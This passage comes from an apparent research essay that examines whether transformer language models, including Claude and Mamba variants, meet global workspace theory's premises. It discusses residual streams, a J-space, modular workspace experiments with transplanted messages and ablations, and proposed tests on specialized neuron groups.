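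The contrast with Mamba may arise partly because Rahbar probed only the outputs of the layers. A flat curve there can't rule out workspace-like content in the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used the Jacobian lens to search for unspoken intermediate concepts in both the residual stream and the recurrent state of Mamba models. In Mamba-2, they recovered more from the state than from the stream on all six kinds of task. On arithmetic with several operations, recovery was 0.80 from the state and 0.46 from the stream, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the model doesn't necessarily use a concept that can be read from it, and when Wang and Reid swapped concepts in these models, the answers changed less reliably than the readouts would suggest.

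Rahbar acknowledges that the same caution applies to the index. A steep curve shows that a classifier can suddenly read something from the stream, but not that one group of neurons put it there for another to use.

### A channel that carries everything

Butlin and colleagues require a workspace to have less capacity than the modules that feed it, taken together, and to have a mechanism that selects what gets in. The residual stream arguably meets the first requirement, since it has far fewer coordinates than the model has neurons. It does not meet the second, because each block adds its whole output to the stream, including bookkeeping such as the length of a line. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes this as a worry about transformers in general, that nothing in them competes for a bottleneck of limited capacity.

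The argument has a worse problem. If the residual stream is the workspace, a specialist spread over two or more layers can't run without it, because its intermediate results have to pass through the stream. The premise about the shared channel would then prevent such a specialist from satisfying the premise about running without workspace access. These specialists include the groups that Han and colleagues found, which extend over many layers.

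The defender therefore needs a narrower channel, and the J-space is the obvious candidate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* counts it as only a partial answer to the worry about competition, because the findings concern a single pass through the model. The defender can now say that a specialist uses the J-space to communicate with other specialists and the rest of the stream for its own internal processing.

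This version is coherent, but there is little evidence for it. Claude keeps writing in Spanish when the J-space contains "French", so whatever selects the language of the text gets its information some other way. The J-space also holds little meaningful content in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, while Han and colleagues found many important language neurons in the early layers of their models. If Claude is organized similarly, its early language neurons must pass on their results outside the J-space. Han and colleagues leave to future work how a language system might send information to a reasoning system.

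Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would relax some of these requirements. They imagine a person whose working memory grows from seven items to ten thousand and see no reason to think this person would stop being conscious, so they don't require the workspace to be small. They also allow a module that sends information to the workspace and receives nothing back, which would help specialists in the early layers of a transformer. But they still require representations from different modules to compete for entry through a bottleneck, and a stream that accepts everything has no such competition.

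### Four modules with one link

By contrast, He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules whose only link is a shared workspace. One module can read records of who holds which object, and another can read records of where each person is. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. The model runs four rounds for each word of an answer. In each round, the modules write messages, which the model mixes by learned weights into a single broadcast that all of them receive.

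Answering "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of record. The four main models answered 98 percent of such questions correctly. With the workspace switched off, their accuracy fell by 69 to 78 percentage points on these questions, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that a single module could answer. The argument predicts this pattern because specialists can each do their own job without the workspace but need it to combine their information.

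Even so, the result doesn't show what the modules send each other. The first module might send the name of the person who has the football, which the second uses to look up the location. Or the first might already have worked out the location, which the second only repeats. He and Wu tested these possibilities by transplanting a message. In the original text, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second text, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They ran the model on the original text but replaced the first module's message with the one it had produced for the second text. A model that doesn't use the message should output "room", and one that repeats an answer contained in the message should output "kitchen". A model that combines the name "Bill" with Bill's location in the original text should output "hospital". The main models gave the combined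 answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent without the transplant.

He and Wu also loosened the boundaries between the modules. In some models, one of the two record readers had access to both kinds of record. Others had a second route between the readers, and He and Wu often switched the workspace off during training so that these models could do the task with either route. A third variant was trained on a different task, with questions of one or two steps. In this variant, a single module read all the records, and the output could also read the workspace directly.

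| Model | Workspace switched off | Transplanted message |
|---|---|---|
| Only link is the workspace | Loses 69 to 78 points on combined questions | Combined answer in 97% of cases |
| One reader sees both kinds of record | Loses 75 points even when the answering module could work alone | Combined answer in 97% of cases |
| Second route between the readers | Loses 22 and 6 of 512 answers in two models | 76 and 134 of 512 answers become combined answers |
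| One module reads everything, output reads the workspace | 2,017 of 2,048 answers stay correct | No answers change |

In the last variant, the modules hardly needed the broadcast because one of them did every step itself. That model differs from the main ones in several respects, so the result can't be attributed to one missing boundary. Giving a reader access to both kinds of record wasn't enough to make the workspace redundant. Training data also mattered. Two models with the same architecture both answered nearly every question and failed without the workspace, but one repeated finished answers while the other combined information.

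A dense transformer resembles the variants with loose boundaries much more than the main models, because its neurons all share one stream. The social neurons don't have to get a conclusion about the physical world through a workspace. They might, but there is no reason in the architecture to assume so, and neither accuracy nor ablation would show whether they do.

Transplanting activations between stories could test whether the social neurons use the physical neurons' output. Suppose Mia bets that a ball will float and Tom bets that it will sink. The ball is cork, so Mia is pleased. In a second story the ball is iron, and Ana is pleased because she bet that it would sink. An experimenter could ask the model who is pleased in the first story while giving the physical neurons their activations from the second. If the change doesn't affect the social neurons, the answer stays "Mia". If the transplanted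 activations already contain the finished answer, it becomes "Ana". If they contain only "sinks", and the social neurons combine that with the bets in the first story, it becomes "Tom". Repeating the test with changes to the J-space blocked would show whether the information travels through it.

He and Wu tried their method on one ordinary dense model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model produced a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. The experiment tested a link between two places in the text whose roles the researchers already knew, so it doesn't yet test communication between groups of neurons. He and Wu name the representations that Gurnee and colleagues discovered as the natural next target.

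### Running with the workspace suppressed

The last premise also has a weak reading, which is true of any neuron group. Neurons keep multiplying and adding no matter what an experimenter removes from the residual stream, so any group can "run" without the workspace. The premise is more useful if it means that the group still performs its function without the workspace.

None of the researchers discussed here have measured this for the domain groups. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space in Claude but didn't identify neuron groups for language, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Han and colleagues identified those groups, but in other models and without suppressing the workspace.

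The indirect evidence differs between domains. Claude could still judge whether sentences were grammatical when its J-space was heavily suppressed, so if it has a similar group of language neurons, they can apparently do at least some of their work without the J-space. The evidence for formal reasoning is mixed, because a first addition seems to happen outside the J-space but later steps use results inside it. Neither study offers a direct test for physical or social reasoning.

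Such a test is feasible with open models. Wang and Reid fitted the Jacobian lens to Pythia-2.8B, a dense transformer, using 1,000 passages. A researcher could do the same for one of the models that Han and colleagues studied, suppress its J-space, and give it their paired problems. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because suppression might block the answer without affecting the specialized neurons. The researcher would also need to check whether the physical neurons still respond differently to a cork ball and an iron one, and whether that difference still affects later layers. If the neurons kept the distinction while the model lost the ability to report it, the result would resemble blindsight.

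The neurons might instead lose the distinction, but that result would be ambiguous, because removing J-space directions could also disrupt neurons that don't normally depend on them. Removing an equally large part of the stream in random directions would show how much disruption to expect.

If a group still works when the workspace is suppressed, that also wouldn't prove that it usually works without the workspace. In the models that He and Wu gave a second route, switching off the workspace caused few additional errors, yet transplanting messages showed that the models used the workspace when it was available. Such a group would still satisfy the premise, which requires only that it can work without the workspace.

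### Modules, specialized neurons or functional roles

The view most favourable to this argument is that the neuron groups are modules in the sense used by global workspace theory. Nobody cited here states this view, so it is an inference. Han and colleagues come close when they call the organization they found a modular architecture and compare it with networks in the human brain, but they don't connect it to the theory. Dehaene and Naccache think modules appear with training, but they don't say which neurons belong to a module.

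Supporters of this argument could fairly object that it is held to a stricter standard than claims about the brain. Neuroscientists accept specialized systems in the brain largely because of selective responses and the selective effects of damage, and they have never shown that those systems communicate only through a workspace. But Dehaene's 1998 model also distinguishes processors from the workspace by anatomy, with local connections within processors and long-range connections in the workspace. A dense model has no comparable difference in wiring, since its neurons for physical reasoning read from the same residual stream as all the others in their layer.

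A second view is that the neuron groups are specialized but are not processors. izaktait comes closest to stating this view, arguing that transformers lack the competing sub-units of a global workspace and that the J-space is better described as a working memory. The post doesn't discuss neuron groups, so applying it to them is again an inference. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* also lends this view some support. It tests current models for six markers, including concurrent functions and limited capacity, and finds at most partial evidence of workspace dynamics in base models.

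*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) presents a theory of general intelligence with a related requirement: a system must have many interconnected experts and a layer that orchestrates them. The theory judges a system by its internal organization because a system could show the outward signs of an ability without the mechanism behind it. By that standard, a set of neurons that matters for physical reasoning would at most be raw material for an expert. The weakness of this second view is that it relies heavily on missing evidence, since nobody has run the tests with mixed prompts, transplants or a suppressed J-space and found that the groups fail them.

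On a third view, the theory requires only functional differentiation, so whether the groups count as separate processors depends on what they do, not on how they are wired. This view is also inferred. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lean towards it by defining consciousness through high-level functional roles and dropping several conditions that others impose, but they still require parallel modules. When they imagine removing the modules from a conscious system, they have no strong intuition that what remains would be conscious.

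If differentiation is enough to make something a specialist, Han and colleagues have already supplied most of the evidence for the argument, and the premises about parallelism and channels hardly matter. But specialists would then be very easy to find. A word processor would have them, for example, because it has separate routines for spelling and page layout.
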